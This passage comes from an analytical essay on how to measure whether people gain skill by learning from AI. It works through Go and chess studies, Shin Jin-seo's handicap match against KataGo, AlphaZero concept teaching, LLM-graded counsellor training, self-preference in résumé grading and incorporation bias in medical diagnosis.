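To judge what a move is worth between humans, rather than between engines or under perfect play, a grader needs to know how people would continue the game. Maia, a chess network trained on human games, predicts the moves of players at a given rating. Park also mentions two successors, Maia-2 and Maia-3, and Allie, which also predicts how long players will think. In 2024 KataGo's developer released a similar network for Go that imitates human players of a chosen rank.

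These models estimate how likely people are to choose a move, but a popular move can be a mistake. Researchers could estimate a move's value by simulating thousands of games that start with it, with the model choosing every later move for both sides. The share of games won would estimate the move's value for players at the level the model imitates. The rules would decide who won each game, so no engine would have to judge the position.

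The estimate would need many games. When the position is close, its standard error is about 50/√N percentage points for N simulated games. With ten thousand games, the error is 0.5 points for one move and about 0.7 for the difference between two moves. That 0.7-point error is as large as the rise that the Go studies measured. Averaging over many positions reduces this random error, but the model may also be wrong in consistent ways. A model that predicts single moves well may still produce unrealistic games, because small mistakes add up over some two hundred moves. It may also miss long sequences that professionals work out at the board.

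Park's chess data would make a good test. When a useful model plays out positions that Stockfish rates as level, it should reproduce the imbalances in human results. According to Park, no existing model ranks positions this way. Until a model passes such a test, its estimate of a move's worth to a human player is a hypothesis with errors of unknown size.

The simulations also depend on which games the model was trained on. Recent Go games were played by people who learned from engines, so a model trained on them will play well after the openings that engines made popular. It may play the older openings less well, so its simulations could favour the new ones. That would be reasonable if the question is which opening suits today's professionals, who have the same habits. To find out whether professionals in 2015 would have won more often with the new openings, researchers would need a model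 trained only on games from before engines became public, but those games would include very few of the positions that the new openings lead to.

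## Match results, ratings and handicap games

The rules of Go determine who won a game, so a result is ground truth. A player who copies a bad move from an engine gets no credit for it in the final score. But results between people show only relative gains, so they can't reveal an improvement that all professionals shared.

Ratings have the same limit. Go and chess players use the Elo system, which predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings:

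expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5, and a player who is 100 points ahead expects 0.64. After the game, each rating moves toward what the result suggests:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. If K is 20 and two players with equal ratings meet, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10, so their average rating stays the same however well they played. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

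The average rating changes when players join or leave. Suppose 100 players have an average rating of 2000. A newcomer enters at 1500, improves until he is as good as the others, and retires at 2000. He has taken 500 points from the other players, whose average is now 1995 although none of them plays worse. Ratings can drift upward in the same way if weak players enter, lose points and quit. A change in professionals' average rating since 2015 would therefore be poor evidence of whether they play better Go.

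### Marks and results in the same games

Match results can still help test an engine's marks. If the marks measure something that matters, players with better marks should win more often. In the 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues describe the gap as "highly correlated" with the outcome.

The gap on a single move is weakly related to winning. Winners' and losers' average gaps differed by only 0.084 standard deviations. The rank test implies that a random move by a winner would have a smaller gap than a random move by a loser about 53 percent of the time.

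A difference of 0.45 points per move adds up to about 34 points by move 150, when each player has made 75 moves. But the winner's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to nearly 100, which necessarily produces a difference of about 50 points over the whole game.

Opening moves make a better test, because a player who gets good marks for the first 30 moves can still easily lose. Choi and colleagues found that players were 2.6 percentage points more likely to win when their Move Quality was one point higher, after accounting for both players' rankings and lasting differences between individuals. So Leela Zero's marks for openings provide some information about who wins games between people.

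Gaining one point on each of 15 moves adds 15 points on Leela Zero's scale, but Choi and colleagues estimated that the player's real chances rose by only about a sixth of that. Gao's komi figures suggested a little over a third. Choi and colleagues' estimate may be too low, since two players who know an opening will both get good marks for it, but only one can win. If their estimate is about right, a player who made the average gain of 0.756 points per move while the opponent made none would win about 2 percent more games.

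This link covers good and bad moves of every kind, so it could come mainly from mistakes that any strong player would recognise. It doesn't show that the particular moves players took from engines after 2017 helped them win. Researchers could test those moves directly by studying the year or two when some professionals had adopted the new corner patterns and others still played the old ones. They could compare each group's win rate with the rate its players' ratings predicted. The players who switched first may have been improving for other reasons, but it would be fair to compare one player's results with each pattern in a year when he used both.

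### Younger players against older ones

If younger players learned more from engines, they should have begun to beat older players more often. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. By the Elo formula, their lead grew from about 22 rating points to about 60.

The older players' share necessarily fell, from 46.9 to 41.5 percent. The figures would be the same if the younger players had improved, the older ones had declined, or both had improved but the younger ones faster.

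A regression that controlled for rankings, colour, komi and lasting differences between players gave a smaller effect of 2.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.6 to 4.2). The effect is smaller partly because the regression also includes games between two younger players, which always produce one younger winner and one younger loser.

Ageing is the most obvious rival explanation. Choi and colleagues classed players as young throughout if they were under 27 in February 2017. The data span nearly five years, and over that time teenage professionals usually get stronger and players in their fifties usually get weaker, with or without engines.

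The regression removes lasting differences in strength between players, and including each player's annual ranking should remove some of the changes in strength as they age. But the ranking will also remove some of the benefit of engines, because players who learn more from them should rise in the rankings. The estimate of 2.4 points could therefore be too high or too low. The researchers found no earlier trend in Move Quality between the age groups, but there could still have been one in wins.

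A simple check would be to repeat the comparison with players who were under 27 in February 2012, before any strong engine existed. If their win rate against older players also rose by about 5 percentage points over the next few years, ageing would be enough to explain the later rise.

### How much of the winning ran through the opening

Choi and colleagues also asked whether younger players won more *because* their openings had improved. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate step, here Move Quality in the first 30 moves, and the part that doesn't.

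The method estimates two links and multiplies them. After engines arrived, younger players' Move Quality rose by 0.203 points more than older players' did. Each point of Move Quality went with 2.6 percentage points more wins. So

0.203 × 2.6 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

of the younger players' gain of 2.4 ran through the opening. These rounded figures give a share of about 22 percent, slightly more than the 18.9 percent that the researchers report.

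The researchers repeated the analysis with the number of large errors, which accounted for 4.2 percent, and the size of the worst mistake, which accounted for 13.1 percent. These shares can't be added together, because one terrible move worsens all three measures. When the researchers included all three at once, 1.8 of the 2.4 points remained. Leela Zero's grades of the openings therefore left three quarters of the younger players' extra wins unexplained.

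Openings may have mattered more than this result suggests. Leela Zero's marks are a noisy measure of how good an opening is, and that noise makes the openings' share look smaller than it is. Players who know an opening also save time for later moves, which could win them games without improving their opening marks. But the remaining three quarters could equally be due to ageing.

Even the 18.9 percent figure rests on the strong assumption that nothing else raised both the opening marks and the chance of winning. If ambitious young players copied engine openings and also spent more hours practising fights, they would get higher marks from Leela Zero and win more games. The analysis would then attribute some of those wins to the openings, even if the copied moves were no better than the old ones. These game results make some real improvement more likely, but they can't show how much of the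 rise in marks was real.

### Chess computers and unequal access

Results are more useful when only some people have access to a teacher, because the researcher then wants to measure a relative gain. This happened in chess decades before AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), *Training with AI*, which covered about 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, when the first commercial model cost $200, but Soviet players had no access until 1989.

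Gaessler and Piezunka compared how players' tournament performance changed as the computers became available in each region. Access helped only players who were weaker than the computers. The researchers think the main benefit was practice, because good human training partners were scarce and a computer was always available.

This comparison did not need an engine to grade the moves. If a Western player had picked up a bad habit from a chess computer, opponents could have exploited it, and the player's results would have suffered. The design's weakness is that the regions differed in more than access to chess computers. Soviet players' lives changed in many other ways around 1989, including how easily they could travel to foreign tournaments.

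The finding can be reconciled with the result for Crazy Stone, whose release did not raise professionals' marks. Crazy Stone was far weaker than every professional in that study, and the chess computers did not help players who were better than the computers either. Both results fit the idea that people gain little from practising with a much weaker program. Neither shows what happens when the program is stronger than everybody, as in Go after 2017. Choi and colleagues found higher marks at every skill level in that period, but Leela Zero did the grading.

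South Korea's military service could provide a similar test in Go. Shin and colleagues had the moves and results of 30,995 matches between 357 Korean professionals. They compared players with and without access to engines to study the gap, but the same comparison could show whether players with access won more. Service itself might harm a player's results, so researchers would have to subtract the change in results for players who served before AlphaGo.

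The main difficulty would be the small number of games, since players in service rarely compete. If thirty of them played fifteen games each, chance alone would give their win rate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is as large as the whole effect Choi and colleagues found for younger players.

### An opponent that doesn't improve

Human opponents change along with the players, but a fixed version of an engine does not. If professionals won 30 percent of their games against it one year and 50 percent five years later, under the same conditions, they would have become better at beating that engine. The rules would decide who won, so the engine would only be an opponent.

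Without a handicap, researchers would learn almost nothing from games between professionals and an AI, because the professionals would lose nearly all of them. Go traditionally solves this problem with handicap games, in which the weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move. Researchers could set the handicap so that the professionals win about half the time, when each result is most informative, and then see whether they need fewer stones over the years.

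Scoring players by their games against an engine doesn't completely remove the effect of shared errors. An engine that overrates a position may also fail to exploit its weaknesses, so a student who makes the same misjudgment could enter the position without being punished. Someone who has studied with KataGo for years may also be able to predict its replies. Results against KataGo could therefore overstate how much better the player would do against other opponents, but a mistaken evaluation would no longer be enough to earn a higher score.

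### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a review on a Go teaching site, explains that the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give each side a roughly equal chance. They also wanted to show that people can use AI to learn to play better.

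| Game | Date | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | 245 moves | Shin resigned |
| 2 | July 19 | 290 moves | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | July 21 | 221 moves | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo covered all three of Shin's games against KataGo. Its first report, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), presented Shin's loss as another failure to get past AI ten years after Lee Sedol. KataGo had surprised him with an early move, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026). His win two days later took almost five hours and made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

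Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leave out how much help Shin Jin-seo had. He played with a two-stone handicap, which is worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

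At the start of the third game, an engine put Shin 18.5 points ahead with a 99 percent chance of winning, the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That is his chance if an engine plays both sides from there. The organisers wanted an even contest, so they clearly didn't expect Shin himself to win 99 games in 100, and he had already lost one game from the same start.

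### How Shin won

In the second game, Shin opened with the flying dagger, the complicated corner pattern that earlier engines had trouble with. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because it settles a large part of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the plan had worked, but that he was under so much pressure in the middle game that he thought he would lose. He then played the endgame accurately enough to keep part of his lead.

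In the calmer third game, KataGo changed its opening, Shin answered solidly, and the two competed for territory without a major fight, according to 信報. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a report in the daily 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun), also credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. 羊城晚报 gives a psychological reason for this approach. When an engine starts a fight or ignores a group in danger, its opponent assumes it has already worked out the answer, and this affects the opponent's choices.

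Judged by points, KataGo outplayed him even in the two games he won. His lead shrank by about 13 points in the second game and by 7 in the third. But a player who starts far ahead can sensibly give up points to keep the position simple, so the lost points need not be mistakes.

Shin's win bears on the question of convergence because he is known for playing like an engine. The website Live in the Future says he matches AI's choices more often than any other player, and cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League that put the average match rate for professionals at 28.5 percent. It argues that he beat KataGo by departing from AI's choices. Shin himself said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to the business daily Edaily's report *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

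Other factors could explain this. A player with a lead of 17 points has good reason to avoid complications, whoever taught him. He also opened the second game with a pattern that professionals have studied extensively with engines. Testing the claim would require comparing his match rate in these three games with his rate in other games where he was far ahead.

### What a proper series would need

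Three games are too few to measure Shin's strength precisely. Two wins out of three are compatible with a true chance of winning anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. There is also no earlier result to compare them with. 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, announced the match as the first against KataGo at two stones. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie had played AlphaGo, a different and weaker program, without a handicap.

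A series of games can measure a player's progress only if the engine's version, hardware and search limit stay the same, along with the time limits and scoring rules. KataGo's developers are still training it, so a player who always faced the latest version and improved as fast as it did would appear to make no progress.

Researchers would also need many more games, about 800 in each period, to distinguish a rise in the win rate from 50 to 55 percent from chance. No single professional could play that many serious games, but a national team could over several years. Adjusting the handicap by a few points of komi instead of whole stones would help keep the games close.

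Players would have to prepare without the test engine, because otherwise they could improve by learning its habits. Testing them against a second, separately trained engine would show whether their gains carried over. Researchers should also exclude any win that came from exploiting a known weakness, such as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups. Some games should be between people, since protecting a large lead against a machine is a special skill that professionals seldom need.

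Such a series could measure only future progress, because nobody played these games in 2015 and the professionals of that time have since studied with engines or grown older. To find out whether engines caused any improvement, researchers would also need to control who studies with them, for instance by giving some young players access a year before others and having both groups play the same fixed opponent.

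## Experiments in which people are taught by a model and then graded

An experimenter who controls which people learn from an AI can show that the AI changed their decisions, but still has to decide which answers count as right.

### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. Each holds or has held a world championship title.

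AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words, so the researchers looked inside the network for the ideas behind them, which they call concepts. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, of the same length. If the concept is strongly present in a position, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (written v · z) gives a high number.

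They used AlphaZero's search to find the weights. From any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that AlphaZero rates lower. A concept that explains the preference should be more present in the preferred line (z⁺) than in a rejected one (z⁻) at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Many lists of weights satisfy these conditions, and the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This sets most weights to zero and keeps only those the conditions require. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

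All of these conditions come from AlphaZero's own rankings. If AlphaZero wrongly ranks one line above another, the method will find a concept that describes the mistake.

The method produced many candidate concepts, some already familiar to chess players and others useful in only one position. To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished version less than 20 percent of the time. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

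A final filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that the researchers could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This is evidence that the concepts are unusual in human play, but it doesn't show whether they are good.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, including the continuations it calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and final tests and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

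| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, since changes of whole puzzles that fit these counts would give at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

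All four players had the lesson, so there was no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. Suppose a puzzle has four sensible moves, one of them the natural choice, and AlphaZero's answer is never the natural one. A player who guesses among all four is right 25 percent of the time. If the player notices that the natural move is always wrong and guesses among the other three, that rises to 33 percent, even though the player hasn't learned any particular concept. The researchers reply that top players routinely look for surprising moves, so the lesson may have primed them less than it would weaker players.

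As a control, the researchers also trained the student program on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than when it trained on examples of a concept. They could have run a similar check on the grandmasters without recruiting anyone else. Each player studied a different set of concepts, so each could also have taken a before-and-after test on concepts that only the others had studied. An equal gain on those concepts would have suggested priming.

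### What counted as correct

An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. The score therefore measures how often players matched AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues carefully describe the result as a better ability to find moves "aligned with AZ's choices". An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail on the puzzles. The researchers removed positions that tablebases had solved, the only ones with a known right answer. They checked AlphaZero's evaluations by having it play against itself. They kept puzzles in which another move was almost as good as AlphaZero's, so a player could choose that move and get no credit. One grandmaster disputed a move that the researchers had counted as correct.

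There are good reasons to think the players learned something valuable. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, and the players couldn't have memorised the answers because the final puzzles were new. Some of the ideas also rest on concrete lines of play that anyone with a strong engine can check. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to that same square. Later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better with the pawn on its new square because Black's king is exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had stayed on its original square.

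But the scores would also have risen if the players had only learned to predict AlphaZero's moves. Because of how the researchers looked for concepts, this is a larger concern than you would expect from AlphaZero's strength. By the Elo formula, a program rated 75 points below another still scores about 39 percent against it. When two such programs disagree, the stronger one's move may be only slightly better, or no better at all.

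Anyone could easily use Stockfish, a chess engine developed independently of AlphaZero, to check whether AlphaZero's solutions are the best moves, because the researchers published all the puzzles. It would be more informative to compare the quality of each grandmaster's moves before and after the lesson, including the moves that didn't match AlphaZero's. Only the researchers can make that comparison, because they withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

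### A game with known payoffs

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, avoided the problem by designing a game in which every choice has a known value. The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners in three steps and collects a reward at each. The rewards start out hidden, and revealing one costs $1 of play money. Each reward is equally likely to be any of four values: −4, −2, 2 or 4 at the first step; −8, −4, 4 or 8 at the second; and −48, −24, 24 or 48 at the third.

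The advantage of looking ahead follows from the rules alone. A player who picks a corner blindly gets 0 on average. Revealing two corners and going to the better one yields 21 on average, for a cost of $2. Revealing two first-step rewards and taking the better one yields only 1.75 on average, less than the $2 cost.

The researchers used an AI method to calculate the best strategy. It breaks planning down into single clicks and works backwards from every state of knowledge a player could end up in. The resulting strategy starts by checking the corners and stops as soon as it finds a 48, without looking at the rewards along the way. An automatic tutor then taught this strategy by grading each click:

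loss = value of the best available click − value of the player's click

The value of a click is the reward the player can expect after it, minus the cost of clicking. Choosing to stop clicking and move the spider also counts as an option. After a mistake, the tutor showed what the best strategy would have done and made the player wait, with longer waits for larger losses.

In the first experiment, 151 people practised on ten rounds and then played twenty without help. One group practised with the tutor, and another had no feedback. A third group learned only whether their first move had been in the right direction. The final score used the rewards people collected, after the cost of their clicks, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best strategy 100:

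score = 100 × (result − result of random choice) / (result of best strategy − result of random choice)

If the tutor had taught a bad strategy, its students would have collected less and scored lower. Later experiments tested people on other tasks:

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves only | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Larger game, straight after training | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
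| Larger game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equal rewards at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first four tests, the tutor's students clearly did better than both other groups. In the road trip test, they beat the people who had practised without feedback, but their lead over the group that got feedback on their moves could easily be due to chance.

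One detail of the scoring looks circular, but it affects only the scale. For the larger game and the road trip, the researchers couldn't calculate the best strategy exactly, so a score of 100 represents a strategy much like the one the tutor taught. If a better strategy existed, every group's score would shrink by the same proportion, and the tutor's students would still come first.

Shin and colleagues claim that Go professionals learn from an AI's reasoning but little from its moves alone. Callaway and colleagues found the same pattern using a score that no AI supplied. People told which way they should have gone did no better than people given no feedback, while feedback on how they planned helped a lot. The participants were recruited online and played a simple game, so the results support the general idea more than the claim about Go professionals.

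### Copying without improving

The experiments used clicks to measure whether people had adopted the AI tutor's strategy, and rewards to measure separately whether it helped. In the first experiment, the tutor's students started by checking a corner in 97.7 percent of test rounds, against 66.1 percent of rounds without feedback. They also made better decisions, and this change in habit was enough to explain their whole advantage.

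In the game with equal rewards at every step, most of the gain seems to have come without close copying. The tutor's students scored 18 points more than people without feedback, but they used a strategy close to the best one in only 16.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for people without feedback. Even if each extra case had raised a score from the average of 59 to a perfect 100, these cases would explain only about 7 of the 18 points. Grading people by how often they matched the best strategy would therefore have missed much of their improvement.

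Callaway and colleagues saw the reverse in a follow-up experiment. They moved people to an environment where the tutor's strategy was neither especially effective nor especially bad, and people kept using it. If the researchers had scored agreement with the tutor, as in the grandmaster study, they could have mistaken this habit for a lasting gain in skill. They regard the habit as a problem to solve before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

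The drawback of known payoffs is that someone has to invent the task. Callaway and colleagues built tasks in which distant rewards vary more than near ones, so looking far ahead was bound to help. In the road trip task, the trip had to end in a city with an airport, and one hotel in such a city always had the lowest price. People learned to plan better in environments of this kind, but the experiments don't show how often life resembles those environments or whether people would recognise one. When the road trip began, the share of people who planned backward dropped sharply in every group.

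### Counsellors who practised with a language model

Replies in a conversation can't be scored from a payoff table. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied 94 novice counsellors who practised by text with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise with or without feedback from another language model, which pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their replies, explained its reasons and suggested other wording. The whole session took 75 minutes.

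Language models also did the scoring, classifying what the counsellors wrote by the same four skills the feedback covered: showing empathy, reflecting back what the patient said, asking questions and limiting suggestions. The table gives each change as a number of standard deviations, a common unit for comparing different kinds of effects.

| Skill | Practice with feedback | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|
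| Reflections and questions | +0.32 to +0.39 | No significant improvement |
| Empathy | +0.23 (not significant) | −0.52 |
| Suggestions (fewer is better) | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.39 |

After training, the group with feedback scored 0.72 standard deviations higher on empathy than the group without it. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

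Random assignment shows that feedback caused the difference in scores. But only the group that received feedback was taught what raises the scoring models' ratings. Similarly, only the professionals outside military service could study with the engine that later graded them. Suppose the feedback often recommends replies that begin "It sounds like you're feeling", and the classifier counts such openings as empathy. Counsellors who adopt the phrase will score higher even if patients find it insincere.

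Some of the results are less exposed to this problem than others. Questions are easy to recognise, so a reader could confirm that counsellors asked more of them. Empathy is a matter of judgment, but most of the gap in empathy came from the decline in the group that practised alone. Those counsellors received no feedback, so phrases learned from feedback can't have affected their scores.

Louie and colleagues suggest that the simulated patients caused the decline. The patients responded much the same whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, so counsellors who practised alone gradually made less effort to show it. The patients were also consistently sceptical of suggestions, and both groups made fewer of them. The counsellors were therefore also learning from how the simulated patients behaved. If real patients welcome empathy more than the simulated ones did, or are open to some suggestions,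 part of what the counsellors learned would be wrong.

Experts provide some protection against this. Counsellors and therapy supervisors helped design the patients and the feedback, and the feedback model trained on examples that experts had annotated. The skills come from established counselling methods, and earlier research links them to a better relationship between therapist and client, which predicts the outcome of therapy. The feedback was therefore probably sensible, but this doesn't show whether the scoring models were equally accurate for counsellors who had received it and those who hadn't.

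The counsellors' written reflections are separate evidence that the feedback changed how they thought about the task, not only their phrasing. Those who had feedback wrote about the importance of listening with empathy, while those who practised alone still concentrated on solutions. But people can adopt a teacher's view of good counselling without becoming better counsellors.

### Scoring the same people twice

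A direct test would have a model and people score the same conversations, without the human raters knowing who had received feedback. If we take the human ratings as the standard, the false gain is the gain in the model's scores minus the gain in the human scores.

Suppose the model's grades show an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations and the human raters' grades show 0.2. Then 0.3 of the improvement comes from qualities that earn higher grades only from the model. If both sets of grades show 0.5, the improvement doesn't depend on the model's particular grading preferences. A study of 94 people with one conversation before training and one after would produce 188 conversations, few enough for people to read them all.

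Human raters can also share a model's errors. Experts trained in the same counselling method as the people who annotated the feedback model's examples will tend to reward the same habits. Their agreement with the model would show that the counsellors had learned the method, but not that the method helps clients. The people who receive the work, such as counselling clients or pupils, are a useful second group of raters. In a negotiation, the parties can compare the deals they reached.

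### Why a language model may favour related work

One reason a language model may score work too highly is *self-preference*, its tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. This could come from familiarity. A language model estimates how likely each next word is, and its own writing consists largely of words it rates as likely. If it also gives higher grades to predictable text, it will favour its own writing without having to recognise it, and will also favour people who write in a similar way.

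*Preference leakage* extends the problem to models that have learned from the judge or a related model, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier. The bias was stronger for smaller student models. The researchers also found the bias hard to detect, especially where the questions or criteria were subjective. Empathy, style and persuasiveness are subjective criteria.

The effect is likely to be in the same direction in people but is probably smaller, because a counsellor may pick up only a few phrases from one session of feedback.

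### Résumés written and graded by the same model

Hiring is a practical case, because applicants write résumés with language models and employers use language models to sort them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) compared how models judged résumés they had written and equivalent ones by people or other models. The models consistently preferred their own résumés to those written by people, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

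The study used two measures from research on fairness. *Statistical parity* compares the rates at which the judge selects résumés from each source. *Equal opportunity* compares those rates only among résumés that deserve selection. The second measure matters because a model might write better résumés, which would justify selecting more of them. Better writing can't explain a gap that remains among equally deserving résumés.

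Larger models preferred their own work more strongly. The study suggests that they may be more sensitive to stylistic features that resemble their own writing. This complicates the argument for a superhuman evaluator, because using a larger model as the judge made this error worse.

Even a small bias can matter when a judge selects only a few people. Suppose an employer shortlists the top fifth of applicants, and scores follow a normal distribution. If the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to the scores of résumés in its own style, and few applicants use that style, their chance of making the shortlist rises from 20 to about 29 percent, even though they are no better qualified.

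Employers could use a judge from an unrelated family of models, though they may not know which model each applicant used. They could have the résumés rewritten in a uniform style before grading, though this removed only about half of the bias when Li and colleagues tried it. They could also reduce each résumé to a list of facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and grade only the list. This would remove more of the style, but it would also hide any real skill in writing.

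An applicant who had a model write their résumé may have learned nothing from it. The study therefore doesn't show how a judge would treat people who practised with a model and then wrote their own résumés. Their wording would probably resemble the model's less closely, so the advantage should be smaller.

### What agreement with human raters leaves open

Defenders of language-model judges can reply that the judges often agree with people. Human raters also disagree with each other, so if a model agrees with them about as often as they agree among themselves, it is reasonable to treat it as one more rater. A model is also cheap enough to grade thousands of conversations, and it doesn't get tired or change its standards halfway through. For many purposes this is a good argument.

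High agreement between a judge and human raters can hide a bias when only one group of participants has learned from a model. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a trained person and one from an untrained person. Human raters prefer the trained person's answer in 50 pairs, so by their standard the training had no effect. The judge agrees with them in 85 pairs. If it favours the trained person in all 15 of the others, it will prefer the trained person's answer in 65 of the 100 pairs, and the training will appear to have worked.

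A check on the judge therefore has to be separate for trained and untrained people. High agreement on work from before the training isn't enough, because the training may be what teaches people to write in a way that the judge overrates. Researchers can have people rate a random sample of the work from each group, measure how far the judge's scores exceed theirs, and subtract the difference:

corrected gain = judge's gain − (excess for trained people − excess for untrained people)

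If the judge's scores show a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, but exceed the human ratings by 0.35 for trained people and 0.10 for untrained people, the corrected gain is 0.25 standard deviations.

This correction takes more human ratings than a quick check would provide. Suppose the gap between the judge and the human raters varies from one piece of work to the next with a standard deviation of 0.7. With 50 pieces from each group, the correction's margin of error is about 0.27, which is larger than the corrected gain. With 200, it is about 0.14. In a study as small as the one on counsellors, researchers would do better to have people rate everything and use the model as a second opinion.

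## Medicine and its independent measures of a correct decision

Medical researchers can often score a decision without asking anyone's opinion of it, because a patient either has a tumour or doesn't. They compare a diagnosis with a *reference standard*, a test or procedure whose result they treat as the truth. According to the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, this is usually the best test available for the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative.

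The best available test may still make mistakes. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for infection at the roots of teeth, distinguishes between how accurate a reference test is and whether it is independent. A three-dimensional dental scan detects only about 90 percent of the disease that tissue samples reveal, but it is independent of an ordinary X-ray if the person reading the scan hasn't seen the X-ray. An expert's reading of the same X-ray that the AI analysed is not independent, so it can show whether the AI agrees with experts about the image, but not whether the patient has the disease.

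### When the AI helps to set the truth

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test under study contributes to the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. The standard is whether the patient had surgery, but surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate. The X-ray will therefore seem more accurate than it is.

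The same bias can favour people who learned from an AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and an AI flags 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctor A learned from the AI and gives the AI's answer for every patient. Doctor B is just as accurate but makes mistakes independently of the AI. A panel that has seen the AI's answers then decides who is sick. It is right whenever the AI is right, but it accepts half of the AI's mistakes.

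| | Scored by true disease | Scored by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Patients counted as sick | 100 | 135 |
| Doctor A, sensitivity | 80% | 93% |
| Doctor A, specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Doctor B, sensitivity | 80% | 57% |
| Doctor B, specificity | 90% | 89% |

The panel repeats 55 of the AI's mistakes, counting 10 sick patients as healthy and 45 healthy patients as sick. Doctor A gets credit for making the same 55 mistakes. Doctor B avoids most of them and loses credit for it, and so appears much worse than an equally good colleague.

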